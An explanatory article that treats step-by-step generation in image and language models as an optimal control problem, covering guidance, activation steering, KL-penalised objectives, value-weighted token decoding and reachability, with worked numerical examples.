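# Steering generative models step by step with optimal control

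## How generation in steps becomes a control problem

Generative models are neural networks that produce images, video, sound or text, and most build their output in steps. An image model starts from random noise and removes a little at a time. A language model writes a word or part of a word, then uses everything written so far to choose the next. Between steps, an outside program can steer the output, for example to keep gore out of a picture or insults out of a reply, without retraining the network. Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to influence such processes. It developed around systems such as autopilots and chemical plants, and it provides a precise vocabulary for generative modelling and theorems about which interventions work.

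### The vocabulary, in a heated room

In a room with a heater, the *state* is the temperature, and the *control input* is the heat the heater adds. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next temperature from the current one and the heat added. A *disturbance* is an influence nobody chose, such as a cold front. The *cost* is a number that measures what the owner wants to avoid, perhaps discomfort plus the fuel bill.

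Suppose that in every ten minutes the room loses a tenth of its temperature difference from outdoors:

$$T_{k+1} = T_k + 0.1\,(T_{\text{out}} - T_k) + u_k .$$

When it is 10 °C outside, an input of 1 degree per step holds the room at 20 °C. A timer can supply this input. Control engineers call such a plan *open-loop* because it fixes the inputs in advance. If the outdoor temperature then falls to 0 °C, the timer keeps supplying 1 degree per step and the room gradually cools to 10 °C. A thermostat is *closed-loop* because it adjusts the input based on the measured temperature. If it adds 0.4 degrees per step for every degree the room is below 20 °C, so that $u_k = 1 + 0.4\,(20 - T_k)$, the room cools only to 18 °C.

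This rule is *proportional control*, and the factor 0.4 is its *gain*. A higher gain brings the room closer to 20 °C, up to a point. If the device can also cool, a gain of 2 makes each deviation reverse direction and grow by 10% at the next step, so the temperature swings more and more widely. Feedback corrects for surprises, but it can cause new errors when it is too strong, and image models have a similar problem.

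For a generative model the same scheme reads

$$x_{k+1} = F_k(x_k) + u_k + w_k ,$$

where $x_k$ is the state, $F_k$ is the step that the base model (the pretrained generator, left alone) would take, $u_k$ is the intervention and $w_k$ is the disturbance. For text the plus sign is loose, since an intervention there usually changes probabilities. *GenCtrl* (2026), a toolkit for testing how far users can control language and image models, adds one more term, the *readout*: a measurement taken from the state, as a thermometer takes one from the room. The toxicity of a reply would be an example. Controlled generation then means bringing the measurement into a desired range, and whether any permitted input can do so is a question about reachable sets.

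### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model learns from spoiled data. During training, a program takes a clean image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$,

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon ,$$

where $\alpha_t$ shrinks and $\sigma_t$ grows as the time $t$ runs from clean data to pure noise. The network learns to undo the mixing. One way to express what it learns is the *score*, $s_t(x) = \nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, the gradient of the log-probability of noisy images at level $t$. The score is an arrow attached to every possible noisy image, and it points towards more probable ones.

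Generation runs the clock backwards. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, give the motion as a differential equation,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(t)\,x - \tfrac{1}{2}\, g(t)^2\, s_t(x),$$

which a sampler follows from $t = T$ down to $t = 0$. The known functions $f$ and $g$ describe how the training procedure shrinks the image and adds the noise. The whole right-hand side is the *velocity field*: it gives the direction and speed in which each noisy image should move. A stochastic version of the sampler doubles the score term and injects fresh noise at every step. Both versions produce the same distribution of images at every noise level, so whoever runs the model can choose how much randomness enters along the way. In the first version, all of it sits in the starting noise.

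Flow models learn the velocity directly. In the most common form, the mixture is a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\varepsilon$, and the velocity $v$ is the average of $\varepsilon - x_0$ over all the pairs $(x_0, \varepsilon)$ that could have produced the current $x_t$. One sampling step of length $\Delta t$ is then $x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - \Delta t\, v(x_t, t)$. (Many papers on flow models reverse the direction of time, with noise at 0 and data at 1.) As sampling proceeds, broad structure appears before detail. Early diffusion samplers needed hundreds or thousands of steps, as Lai and colleagues note, but better numerical solvers have reduced the usual number to tens.

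A safety check faces an obvious difficulty here: halfway through, there is only a noisy image to look at. The *clean-sample prediction* gets round it. A result known as Tweedie's formula turns the score into an estimate of the finished sample in one step:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t + \sigma_t^2\, s_t(x_t)}{\alpha_t}, \qquad \text{or, for the straight-line flow,} \quad \hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,v(x_t,t).$$

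A classifier that has only ever seen finished images can therefore judge $\hat{x}_0$ while the real sample is still half noise.

However, this estimate is an average over all the clean samples that could lie behind the noisy one. For a toy data set with only two equally common "images", the numbers +1 and −1, the formula on the straight-line path reduces to $\hat{x}_0 = \tanh\!\big((1-t)\,x_t / t^2\big)$. At $t = 0.8$, early in generation, a noisy value of 0.5 gives a prediction of about 0.155, which is neither of the two possible outcomes. At $t = 0.2$, the same noisy value gives 1.00 to two decimals. An early prediction for a real image is likewise a blur of many possible pictures, so a classifier's output on it may be a poor guide to any of them.

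### From token to token, and from layer to layer

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The last layer produces a number for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts these numbers into probabilities. A decoding rule then picks the next token. In top-k sampling, for example, the program draws at random from the k most probable tokens. The program adds the chosen token to the text and sends the longer text through the layers again, repeating this until it picks a special end token. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) compares this cycle to a feedback loop, since each output becomes part of the next input.

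The layers form a process of their own. The numbers that pass between them are the network's *activations*, and in most modern designs a layer adds a correction to them without replacing them:

$$z(k+1) = z(k) + (\text{output of layer } k).$$

Numerical analysts call this pattern Euler's method, the simplest way to approximate a solution to a differential equation in small steps. On this reading, the network's depth is time and the activations are the state that changes over time. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues treat the network's weights as the control input and describe training as open-loop design, because one setting of the weights has to work for every training example. During generation the weights are fixed, and the control input is whatever an intervention adds to the activations.

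Treating depth as time has already produced findings about unsteered networks. Theory for a simplified transformer (the design behind most language models) predicts that the activations at all positions in a text drift towards a common value as depth increases. Three of the survey's four authors tested this on two older language models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 2.7B, by repeatedly feeding the last layer's output back into the first layer. After four passes of one sentence through GPT-2 XL, the output was the word "The", repeated. The same collapse occurred with random weights, which suggests that the architecture causes it. No one runs a language model this way in practice, so the experiment is evidence about where the dynamics lead over many passes and much weaker evidence about what happens within a single ordinary pass.

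Generation thus offers three kinds of time.

| | Denoising steps | Tokens | Network layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The noisy sample | The text so far | The activations |
| What the base model does in one step | Moves the sample along the velocity field | Draws a token and appends it | Adds the layer's output |
| Typical control input | A guidance term | A change in token probabilities | A steering vector |
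| Randomness | Starting noise, sometimes fresh noise at each step | The draw of each token | None, for a given text |
| Number of steps | Usually tens | The length of the text | The depth of the network |

These clocks are nested, because every denoising step and every new token requires a full pass through the layers. A method that acts on layers therefore acts many times during one output. Besides the randomness in the table, disturbances include errors in the network's learned score, which is never exact. They can also include prompts that users word deliberately to disrupt the safety measure.

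### Where an input can enter

*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) sorts control methods for language models by whether they change the prompt, the parameters or the activations. Editing parameters alters the base model itself, so it falls outside control during generation. With image models and decoding included, there are four remaining places to intervene. An intervention can rewrite or extend the prompt, with each turn of a dialogue as one step. Most users have only this kind of access, and *GenCtrl* concentrates on it. An intervention can also shift the noisy sample between denoising steps, alter activations inside the network, or change the token probabilities just before sampling, for example by setting some of them to zero. These last three require access to the running model, which the operator of a service has but an outside tester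 often lacks.

*Classifier-free guidance* is the most widely used intervention on the noisy sample. Its older relative, classifier guidance, trains a separate classifier on noisy images and adds the gradient of its log-probability for the wanted label to the score. As *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance* (2026) sets out, Bayes' rule makes this sum exactly the score of the labelled images when the added term has weight 1, and a larger weight exaggerates the label. The classifier-free version needs no classifier. During training, the program withholds the label or text prompt $c$ at random, typically one time in ten, so that a single network learns to predict both with the condition and without it ($\varnothing$). At each sampling step the two predictions combine into

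$$\hat{v} = v(x_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\big[\,v(x_t,t,c) - v(x_t,t,\varnothing)\,\big].$$

A guidance scale of $w = 1$ gives the ordinary conditional model, and a scale above 1 deliberately pushes past the conditional prediction. The method needs a second network evaluation per step, but the gain can be large. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that a scale of 1.5 cut the FID from 9.62 to 2.27 for DiT-XL/2, which generates images of a given class of object. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images lie from those of real ones, so lower is better. Safety work can use an unwanted concept as the condition and flip the sign of the difference to steer away from it.

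*CFG-Ctrl* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this formula as proportional control, where the bracketed difference corresponds to the temperature error and $w$ is the gain. It attributes a familiar defect, the oversaturated colours and warped shapes seen at high scales, to the instability that excessive gain produces. The analogy is looser than the mathematics suggests, because a thermostat compares the room with a target, while the bracket compares two predictions of the same network. The difference can therefore shrink to zero when the condition no longer affects the prediction, even if the picture does not satisfy the condition. Each correction also ignores how later steps will carry it forward. Lai and colleagues show that, for this reason, a sampler that follows a strengthened score at every step does not in general produce the distribution that the strengthened score seems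 to define, even with perfect networks.

*Activation steering* adjusts a layer's activations during generation, much as guidance adjusts the noisy sample. In its simplest form, a researcher averages the activations at one layer over texts that show some trait, such as rudeness, and subtracts the average over texts that do not. The difference is a direction $d$. During generation, the program replaces the activation $h$ at that layer with $h + a\,d$, where the size of $a$ sets the strength and its sign determines whether the trait increases or decreases. The weights do not change, and the only extra computation is one vector addition. With a constant $a$, the method is open-loop because the adjustment does not depend on $h$. Suppose that $d$ has length 1, that activations measuring above 0.5 along it tend to accompany rude text, and that $a$ is always −0.4. A token measuring 0.7 drops to 0.3,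 but one measuring 1.2 drops only to 0.8, which is still above 0.5, and one measuring 0.1 gets the same push although it needs none. A closed-loop version would measure each activation first and apply −0.2, −0.7 and 0, respectively. Both versions assume that a single direction captures the trait, which has to be tested for each model and each trait.

### What later steps can still change

Every step changes every pixel, so until the end of sampling, later steps can correct early errors, including those caused by a correction based on a mistaken prediction. Changing the outcome takes a larger push as sampling proceeds. In the toy example with outcomes +1 and −1, the deterministic flow carries every positive value to +1 and every negative value to −1. A noisy copy of +1 lies on average at 0.2 when $t = 0.8$, so a push of 0.2 brings it to the dividing line. At $t = 0.2$ it lies on average at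 0.8 and needs a push four times as large.

An emitted token is normally final, because the standard loop only adds tokens to the end of the text. If a reply has printed someone's home address, later sentences cannot remove it. A program can discard the last few tokens and draw again, which wastes some computation, but only if it has not yet shown them to the reader. A later layer can cancel what an earlier one added to the activations, but only until the model draws the token. A method for text therefore has to recognise a bad continuation before the decisive word appears, while a method for images can act on a rough estimate and improve it as the noise clears.

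### Where the control view came from

Nosrati and colleagues trace the shared history of feedback and machine intelligence to Norbert Wiener, who in 1948 made feedback the central idea of cybernetics, his theory of self-regulating systems. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, later took much of its mathematics from optimal control. In the 1980s researchers noticed that backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, follows from the equations of optimal control. In the following decades, as very deep networks appeared, researchers began to treat layers as small steps of a differential equation. Training from human feedback, which spread in 2022, is also a feedback loop, with people's ratings as the signal and the learning algorithm as the controller. This loop changes the model's weights during training, but the ratings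 no longer correct anything once the model is running.

The survey by Rodríguez Abella and colleagues, published in an engineering magazine in October 2026, shows how control theorists now see the field. It formulates alignment with human intentions either as safety enforcement, where a controller keeps the network away from forbidden behaviour, or as tracking, where the controller makes the network follow a desired course. The survey presents control during generation as attractive partly because alignment by training is expensive. Its examples are a filter that removes undesirable words before sampling, a single adjustable token in front of the prompt, and minimal changes to activations that would otherwise lead to toxic text. However, the main body of the survey deals with training, the functions that networks can represent, and the collapse of activations in very deep networks; it does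 not cover diffusion sampling. Safety appears under "Other research directions", among work that the survey describes as recent and exploratory.

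## Stating the goal and the price of intervening

Control engineers minimise the sum of the harm in the finished output and a penalty for departing from what the base model would have done. Without the penalty, a program could make every picture safe by returning a grey square each time.

### Input energy plus terminal cost

For a deterministic flow sampler, the standard problem is

$$\min_u \int_0^1 \|u(x,t)\|^2\,dt + \lambda\, c(x(1)), \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = v(x,t) + u(x,t).$$

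Here time runs from pure noise at $t = 0$ to the finished sample at $t = 1$. The integral, called the *input energy*, adds up the squared size of the intervention over the whole run. The terminal cost $c$ might be a classifier's score for violence in the finished picture. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the terminal cost counts relative to the input energy, so at $\lambda = 0$ the best input is zero.

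Because the penalty grows with the square of the push's size, a push twice as large incurs four times the penalty, which favours many small pushes over one large one. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (Guo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem for any penalty that rises more and more steeply with the size of the push. In its examples, a fourth power spreads the effort more evenly over the steps than a square does.

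### A worked example with one number

Suppose that the state is a single number, that the base model leaves it where it is, and that the aim is to finish near a target $m$:

$$dx = u\,dt, \qquad \text{cost} = \int_0^1 u^2\,dt + \lambda\,(x(1) - m)^2 .$$

At time $t$, a stretch of length $1-t$ remains. With a quadratic price, a constant input is the cheapest way to cover any given distance, so the remaining cost is $u^2(1-t) + \lambda\,(m - x - u(1-t))^2$. Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives the best input, and putting that input back into the cost gives the value function $V$, the lowest total cost still attainable from $x$ at time $t$:

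$$u = \frac{\lambda (m-x)}{1+\lambda(1-t)}, \qquad V(x,t) = \frac{\lambda (m-x)^2}{1+\lambda(1-t)} .$$

With $\lambda = 10$, $m = 1$ and $x = 0$, a controller that starts at $t = 0$ applies a constant input of 0.91 and finishes at 0.91, and its energy and terminal penalty add up to 0.91. One that starts at $t = 0.9$ applies an input of 5 and finishes at 0.5, for a total of 5. It could still reach 0.91, but that would take ten times the energy (8.3 instead of 0.83), so with this $\lambda$ finishing at 0.5 gives a lower total.

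The formula is a feedback rule because it contains the current $x$. If a disturbance leaves the state at 0.2 instead of 0.45 at half time, the input rises from 0.91 to 1.33 and the run ends at 0.87. An open-loop plan would keep the input at 0.91, and the run would end at 0.65.

The even spread of effort in this example depends on a base model that does nothing. Guo and colleagues also work out a one-dimensional flow that carries noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to data with standard deviation 1. The best input is strongest at $t = \sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$. For $\sigma = 2$ this is $t = 0.8$, and the first push is 45% as strong as the push at that time. This is because the flow squeezes the values together until $t = 0.8$ and then spreads them slightly, so a push at the start shrinks to half its size by the end, while a push at $t = 0.8$ grows by 12%. Real image models have no such formula,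 and the calculation mainly shows that the best timing depends on the base model's own motion.

### Why energy measures departure from the base model

With a sampler that injects fresh noise at every step, the problem becomes

$$\min_u \; \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^1 \tfrac{1}{2}\|u(X_t,t)\|^2\,dt + \lambda\, c(X_1)\right], \qquad dX_t = \big(b(X_t,t) + \sigma_t\, u(X_t,t)\big)\,dt + \sigma_t\, dB_t .$$

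The function $b$ is the base sampler's average motion, $dB_t$ is the random noise and $\sigma_t$ is its strength. The input is now multiplied by $\sigma_t$, so its size is measured relative to the noise. The factor ½ is a convention that only rescales $\lambda$.

In this setting the energy has a meaning that it lacks without noise. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of a distribution $q$ from a distribution $p$ is the average of $\log(q/p)$ over outcomes drawn from $q$. It is zero when the two agree, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Consider one step of length $\Delta$. The base sampler's next state follows a Gaussian, or bell curve, with variance $\sigma^2\Delta$. The input moves the centre of the curve by $\sigma u \Delta$ and leaves its width alone. The KL divergence between two such curves is the squared distance between their centres, divided by twice the variance:

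$$\frac{(\sigma u \Delta)^2}{2\sigma^2 \Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}u^2\Delta .$$

The divergences of successive steps add up, so the expected energy over a whole run equals the KL divergence between the controlled and the uncontrolled process. Girsanov's theorem makes this exact in continuous time for runs that begin from the same noise, as *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) explains.

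The same push therefore adds less divergence where the sampler is noisier, because the base model is more likely to have made that move by chance. If one step's noise has standard deviation 0.1, moving the state by 0.1 adds half a nat. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the same move adds an eighth of a nat. The identity between energy and divergence fails for a noise-free sampler, because the base model would never have taken the controlled path. The divergence is then infinite, and the energy is only a penalty that the designer has chosen.

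KL divergence is also a choice. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes it as a common starting point in research on safety and alignment, but notes that recent work has challenged it. One weakness is that it measures changes in probability without regard to meaning, so swapping one harmless phrase for another can be penalized as heavily as swapping a true statement for a false one.

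### The distribution that an ideal controller produces

It helps to set the individual steps aside and ask which distribution over finished outputs would be best. Let $p$ be the base model's distribution and $q$ any alternative, and define

$$p^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{-\lambda c(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-\lambda c(x)}\big].$$

Substituting this definition into the KL divergence gives an identity:

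$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_q[c] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*) - \log Z .$$

The left side is the objective. On the right, only the first term depends on $q$, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $q = p^*$. The best distribution is therefore the base distribution with every output reweighted by $e^{-\lambda c}$, an operation called *exponential tilting*.

Suppose that 5% of a model's pictures are unsafe and that each unsafe picture has a penalty of 2 after weighting. Tilting multiplies the probability of unsafe pictures by $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ and rescales, which leaves 0.7% unsafe. A penalty of 5 leaves 0.035%, and only an infinite penalty leaves none. The probabilities of all safe pictures rise by the same factor, so their relative proportions don't change, as a designer who wants to affect only unsafe pictures would want.

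An infinite penalty allows only safe outputs, and the closest distribution to $p$ that meets this condition has a KL divergence of $-\log P(\text{safe})$ from $p$. This is 0.05 nats for the model above and 3 nats for a prompt on which the base model would be unsafe 95% of the time. No steering method can guarantee safety with a smaller divergence, so the divergence required depends mostly on how unsafe the base model already is.

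### From the whole output to a single step

A sampler cannot pick finished pictures from $p^*$ directly. It has to move towards them one step at a time, and the value function shows how. For the noisy problem,

$$V(x,t) = -\log h(x,t), \qquad h(x,t) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{-\lambda c(X_1)} \,\big|\, X_t = x\big].$$

Although $V$ is the lowest cost attainable with control, the expectation is over what the *uncontrolled* base model would do from here. An engineer can therefore estimate the expectation, in principle, by letting the base model finish many times from this point and averaging. With an infinite penalty on unsafe outputs, $h$ is the probability that the base model finishes safely without control.

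The *Doob h-transform*, which takes its name from the probabilist Joseph Doob, turns this function into steps. It multiplies the probability of each possible next state $y$ by the improvement in $h$ that $y$ would bring:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\,\frac{h(y,\,t+\Delta)}{h(x,\,t)} .$$

The base model's average of $h$ over the next states equals $h$ at the present one, so the new probabilities add up to 1. When the steps are short, $\log h$ is nearly a straight slope over the range of likely next states. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a slope gives another Gaussian of the same width, with its centre moved by the variance times the slope. The best correction to the sampler's motion is thus

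$$\sigma_t\sigma_t^\top\, \nabla_x \log h(x,t) = -\sigma_t\sigma_t^\top\, \nabla_x V(x,t),$$

the covariance of the noise times the gradient of the log of $h$. Classifier guidance, according to *Learnable Chernoff Baselines*, is the special case in which the reward is the log-probability of a class.

Suppose that −1 is forbidden in the toy data set with the two outcomes +1 and −1. Early in a run, the outcome is open from almost every state, and the ideal controller barely intervenes. When the mixture is 80% noise, a sample at −0.5 still has a 42% chance of ending at +1, and the gradient of $\log h$ there is 0.36. When the mixture is 20% noise, the chance is about two in a billion and the gradient is 40, while a sample at +0.5 needs almost no correction.

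With a finite penalty for unsafe endings, the best policy late in generation can be not to intervene. Ensuring that the sample at −0.5 ends at +1 has a control cost of 0.86 nats at the 80% stage and 20 nats at the later 20% stage. If the penalty is only 2, the best policy at the later stage is to leave the sample alone and incur the penalty. A designer who sets a moderate $\lambda$ therefore accepts, perhaps without noticing, that some unsafe outputs will go through once they are far enough along.

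All of this assumes that $h$ is known. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) gives the same value formula for discrete diffusion steps and notes that the exact value is usually intractable, so practical methods estimate it. If the estimates at successive steps are inconsistent with each other, the corrected steps no longer combine into the tilted distribution. Planning a few steps ahead is one way to improve the estimate.

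### What the starting noise has already settled

Even an exact controller can fail to produce the tilted distribution, because it cannot change the starting noise. Suppose a sampler begins at one of two noise values with equal probability. The base model produces a safe output 90% of the time from the first value and 10% of the time from the second, so 10% of its safe outputs come from the second value. A controller with an infinite penalty on unsafe outputs makes both starts safe but leaves their probabilities unchanged, so half of its outputs come from the second value. Its KL divergence from the base model is 1.2 nats, against 0.69 for the tilted distribution.

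Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this the *initial value function bias*. They prove that it vanishes when the finished sample is statistically independent of the starting noise, which requires adding a specific amount of noise during generation. For the straight-line flow, their formula gives $\sigma_t = \sqrt{2(1-t)/t}$. This is infinite at the start, 1.4 halfway through and zero at the end, so the early steps remove the sample's dependence on the starting noise. Most flow models add no noise during generation, so each starting point leads to only one sample and reweighting has no effect. Language models avoid the problem because they start from a prompt, not from random noise.

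### Reweighting tokens

For text, the KL divergence between the controlled and the original next-token probabilities takes the place of the energy, again summed over steps. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, state the exact solution. In terms of costs, each candidate token $z$ gets the probability

$$\pi^*(z) \propto p(z)\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{-\lambda c} \,\big|\, z\big],$$

where the expectation runs over the base model's ways of finishing the text after $z$. This is the Doob transform again, with a token in the place of a small movement.

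Suppose the base model chooses token A with probability 0.9 and token B with probability 0.1. Half of the continuations after A are safe, and all of those after B are. With a penalty of 2 on unsafe endings, A gets the weight $0.9 \times (0.5 + 0.5\,e^{-2}) = 0.51$ and B keeps 0.1, so A's probability falls only to about 0.84. With an infinite penalty, the weights are 0.45 and 0.1, and A's probability is still about 0.82.

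The controller changes the first token's probabilities only slightly because it can make most of the correction later. At a penalty of 2, it cuts the share of unsafe continuations after A from 50% to 12%. Overall, unsafe endings fall from 45% to 10%. The change to the first token accounts for only about 7% of the total divergence, and alone it would have reduced unsafe endings only to 42%. Avoiding A altogether would have required a large divergence from the base model, which nearly always produces A, and would have ruled out many safe texts.

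*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which dates from 2023, uses a simpler rule. It reweights each token by the exponential of its average future reward, whereas the exact rule averages the exponentials. In the example, A's average penalty is 1, so its weight is $0.9\,e^{-1} = 0.33$ and its probability falls to 0.77. As the penalty grows without limit, A's probability falls to zero. The text is then always safe, but the divergence is 2.3 nats, compared with 0.6 under the exact rule.

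The simpler rule correctly solves the problem that Mudgal and colleagues posed, which weighs the divergence at one token against the expected reward if the base model generates the rest. It is the best rule when only one intervention is allowed. Applied at every token, it overcorrects, because each correction is calculated as if no others will follow.

*Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) makes the opposite assumption, that the best possible continuation will follow, and targets the reward under that continuation. A fully safe continuation exists after A, so A is as good as B by this standard and keeps its 0.9. The only difference between the three rules is the assumption about the rest of the text.

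| Rule | Assumption about later tokens | Probability of A, penalty 2 | Probability of A, infinite penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled Decoding (Mudgal and colleagues) | The base model continues alone | 0.77 | 0 |
| Exact rule (Zhou and colleagues) | Control continues, at a price | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Ideal target of Transfer Q* (Chakraborty and colleagues) | The best continuation follows, free of charge | 0.90 | 0.90 |

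Obtaining any of these values takes extra work. Mudgal and colleagues train a separate network, the *prefix scorer*, to predict the final reward from an unfinished text. In one version, the base model writes complete responses, a reward model scores them, and the prefix scorer learns to predict that score from every prefix of the response. The base model stays frozen, and a user can change the strength of control or combine scorers for several goals during generation.

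Sampling the best continuation is harder, because it would require an ideally aligned model. Chakraborty and colleagues use an existing aligned model as a stand-in. At each step, their program takes ten candidate tokens, has the aligned model complete the response after each one, scores the completions and reweights the candidates. The average reward was up to 1.45 times that of Controlled Decoding, and GPT-4 rated the responses at least as good on 65 to 67% of 300 prompts. However, the comparison used a simplified Controlled Decoding without a trained scorer, so it probably overstates the newer method's advantage. Writing ten full continuations for every token also takes a lot of computation. Their theorem limits the divergence from the original model to $(1/\beta + T/\alpha)\,r_{\max}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how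 strongly divergence is penalized during decoding and the earlier alignment, respectively. With $\alpha = 1$ and rewards of at most 1, this limit can exceed 500 nats for a text of 500 tokens, which is too loose to restrict the model much.

Experiments by Zhou and colleagues support the exact rule, although they tested mathematics, not safety. They guided Llama 3 8B, a language model, on grade-school word problems. Accuracy rose from 69.1% to 77.8% with Controlled Decoding and to 78.4% with the exact rule. The exact rule was only slightly more accurate, but its divergence was much smaller, at 2.65 compared with 6.39 for Controlled Decoding. On harder competition problems with Llama 3.1 8B, the exact rule scored 46.7% at a divergence of 8.69, and Controlled Decoding scored 45.3% at 26.8. A value network with one billion parameters was enough to raise the score of a model seventy times its size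 from 60.6% to 63.1% on the competition problems.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) points out two further drawbacks of exponential reweighting for safety work. It changes probabilities whenever candidate tokens differ in value, even in texts that would have ended safely anyway. It also amplifies errors in the estimated values. If the estimated chance of a safe ending is off by at most $\eta$, reweighting can put up to $\tanh(\lambda\eta/2)$ of the probability on the wrong tokens. For $\eta = 0.1$, that is 5% at $\lambda = 1$ and 46% at $\lambda = 10$. Raising the penalty to be safer therefore makes the method more dependent on a scorer that is least reliable on unfamiliar text.

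### Pulling a correction back through the denoiser

For images, one way to approximate the missing value function is to apply the reward to the clean-sample prediction $\hat{x}$. *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance*, from October 2026, builds a method called Variational Optimal Guidance (VOG) on this idea. With a reward $f$ on finished pictures, $\log h(x,t)$ becomes approximately $\lambda f(\hat{x}(x))$, and the chain rule gives its gradient:

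$$\nabla_x \log h \approx \lambda\, J^\top \nabla f(\hat{x}), \qquad J = \frac{\partial \hat{x}}{\partial x} .$$

The denoiser's *Jacobian* $J$ measures how much each pixel of the predicted picture changes when a pixel of the noisy one changes. The gradient $\nabla f$ describes a desirable change to the finished picture, and multiplying it by $J^\top$ converts it into a change to the noisy sample. This step, the *pullback*, takes one extra backward pass through the network. Plain classifier-free guidance skips this step and adds its correction directly to the noisy sample.

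The pullback should help because a denoiser responds mainly to changes that are plausible in real pictures. For example, if all valid data lie on a horizontal line in a plane, an ideal denoiser's output does not depend on a noisy point's vertical position, so $J^\top$ removes the vertical part of any proposed correction. The paper's theorem generalises this to Gaussian data that fill a flat, low-dimensional subspace. If the denoiser is optimal, the exact pullback has no component that points out of the subspace.

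Real images do not lie in a flat subspace, and the theorem covers only the added correction, not the whole path of the sample. It also does not cover the program that produced the results, which replaces the exact pullback with a per-pixel factor that takes less computation, reuses that factor over several steps and smooths the guidance signal over time. The program's reward is the same contrast that classifier-free guidance uses, so the experiments concern fidelity to an object class, not safety.

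A toy test on points along branching trees in the plane measured loss of coverage under guidance, using recall, which is roughly the share of the true distribution that the samples cover. At a guidance scale of 4, classifier-free guidance reached a recall of 0.876 with two classes and 0.779 with three, while VOG reached 0.957 and 0.933.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, VOG lowered the FID of DiT-XL/2 from 7.58 to 4.44 at 25 sampling steps, from 3.69 to 2.99 at 50, and from 2.27 to 2.04 at 250, so the advantage was largest with the fewest steps. FID fell in all twelve combinations of model and guidance schedule, but recall, which measures coverage, rose in six and fell in the other six. In the 250-step test, precision, roughly the share of generated images that look real, dropped from 0.829 to 0.756. Generation took 1.55 times as long as with classifier-free guidance.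 Computing the pullback with the Jacobian of the already guided prediction, instead of the ordinary conditional one, raised FID from 2.04 to 5.48.

### Training the controller into the weights

A provider who wants the same correction for every user can do the extra computation once, during training. Adjoint Matching (Domingo-Enrich et al.) trains a flow or diffusion model to add the optimal input itself. In each round, the program generates samples with the memory-erasing noise schedule. It then works backwards from each finished sample to compute the *adjoint*, which measures how a small change at each earlier step would have altered the terminal cost. Finally, it adjusts the weights so that the network's departure from the base model matches the negative adjoint, scaled by the noise.

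This procedure settles only at the optimal input, provided the network can represent it. After training, the model samples from the tilted distribution under any noise schedule, including one with no noise, and generation takes no more computation than before.

Training is slow, and the very large early noise makes it harder. Guo and colleagues train a noise-free version and compute the adjoint only over the last few steps. This cut the time for one update of the image model FLUX.2-Klein from 345 to 32 seconds, but they give up the guarantee of reaching the exact tilted distribution.

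A trained-in controller is also harder to adjust than one that acts during generation, because changing the goal or its weight relative to the penalty on departure requires more training. And that penalty does not protect every quality people care about. *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance* includes a training method that limits how far each target picture can move from the model's own output. After twenty updates of the image model Z-Image-Turbo, a preference score that was part of the training reward rose from 6.72 to 13.79. DeQA, an image-quality score that the training did not use, fell from 4.44 to 4.24, and it also fell under all four rival training methods.

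## Checking what an intervention can reach

An optimal controller picks the best of the allowed inputs. If none of them can produce the wanted output, it still picks the one with the lowest total cost, and giving the terminal cost more weight adds input energy without reaching the target. Engineers therefore check what the inputs can reach before they design a controller. The same check can show which harmful outputs a prompt could produce. A text that the base model would write once in a billion runs is still a hazard if some prompt makes it nearly certain.

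### Definitions, and two heated rooms

For a starting state $x_0$, a set $\mathcal{U}$ of allowed inputs and $t$ steps, the *reachable set* is

$$\mathcal{R}(x_0,\mathcal{U},t) = \{\,y : \text{some } u_0,\dots,u_{t-1} \in \mathcal{U} \text{ gives } y_t = y\,\},$$

where $y_t$ is the readout after $t$ steps, such as a toxicity score. A system is *controllable* on a set of outputs if every starting state can reach every output in that set. Both properties depend on $\mathcal{U}$, so an output may be out of reach for someone who types prompts and within reach for someone who edits activations.

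A linear system $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k$ whose state consists of $n$ numbers is controllable if and only if the matrix $[B,\ AB,\ \dots,\ A^{n-1}B]$ has rank $n$. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025), which applies the idea to the Mamba family of language models, explains that this condition requires the effects of the inputs $u_k$, passed on through $A$, to span the whole state space.

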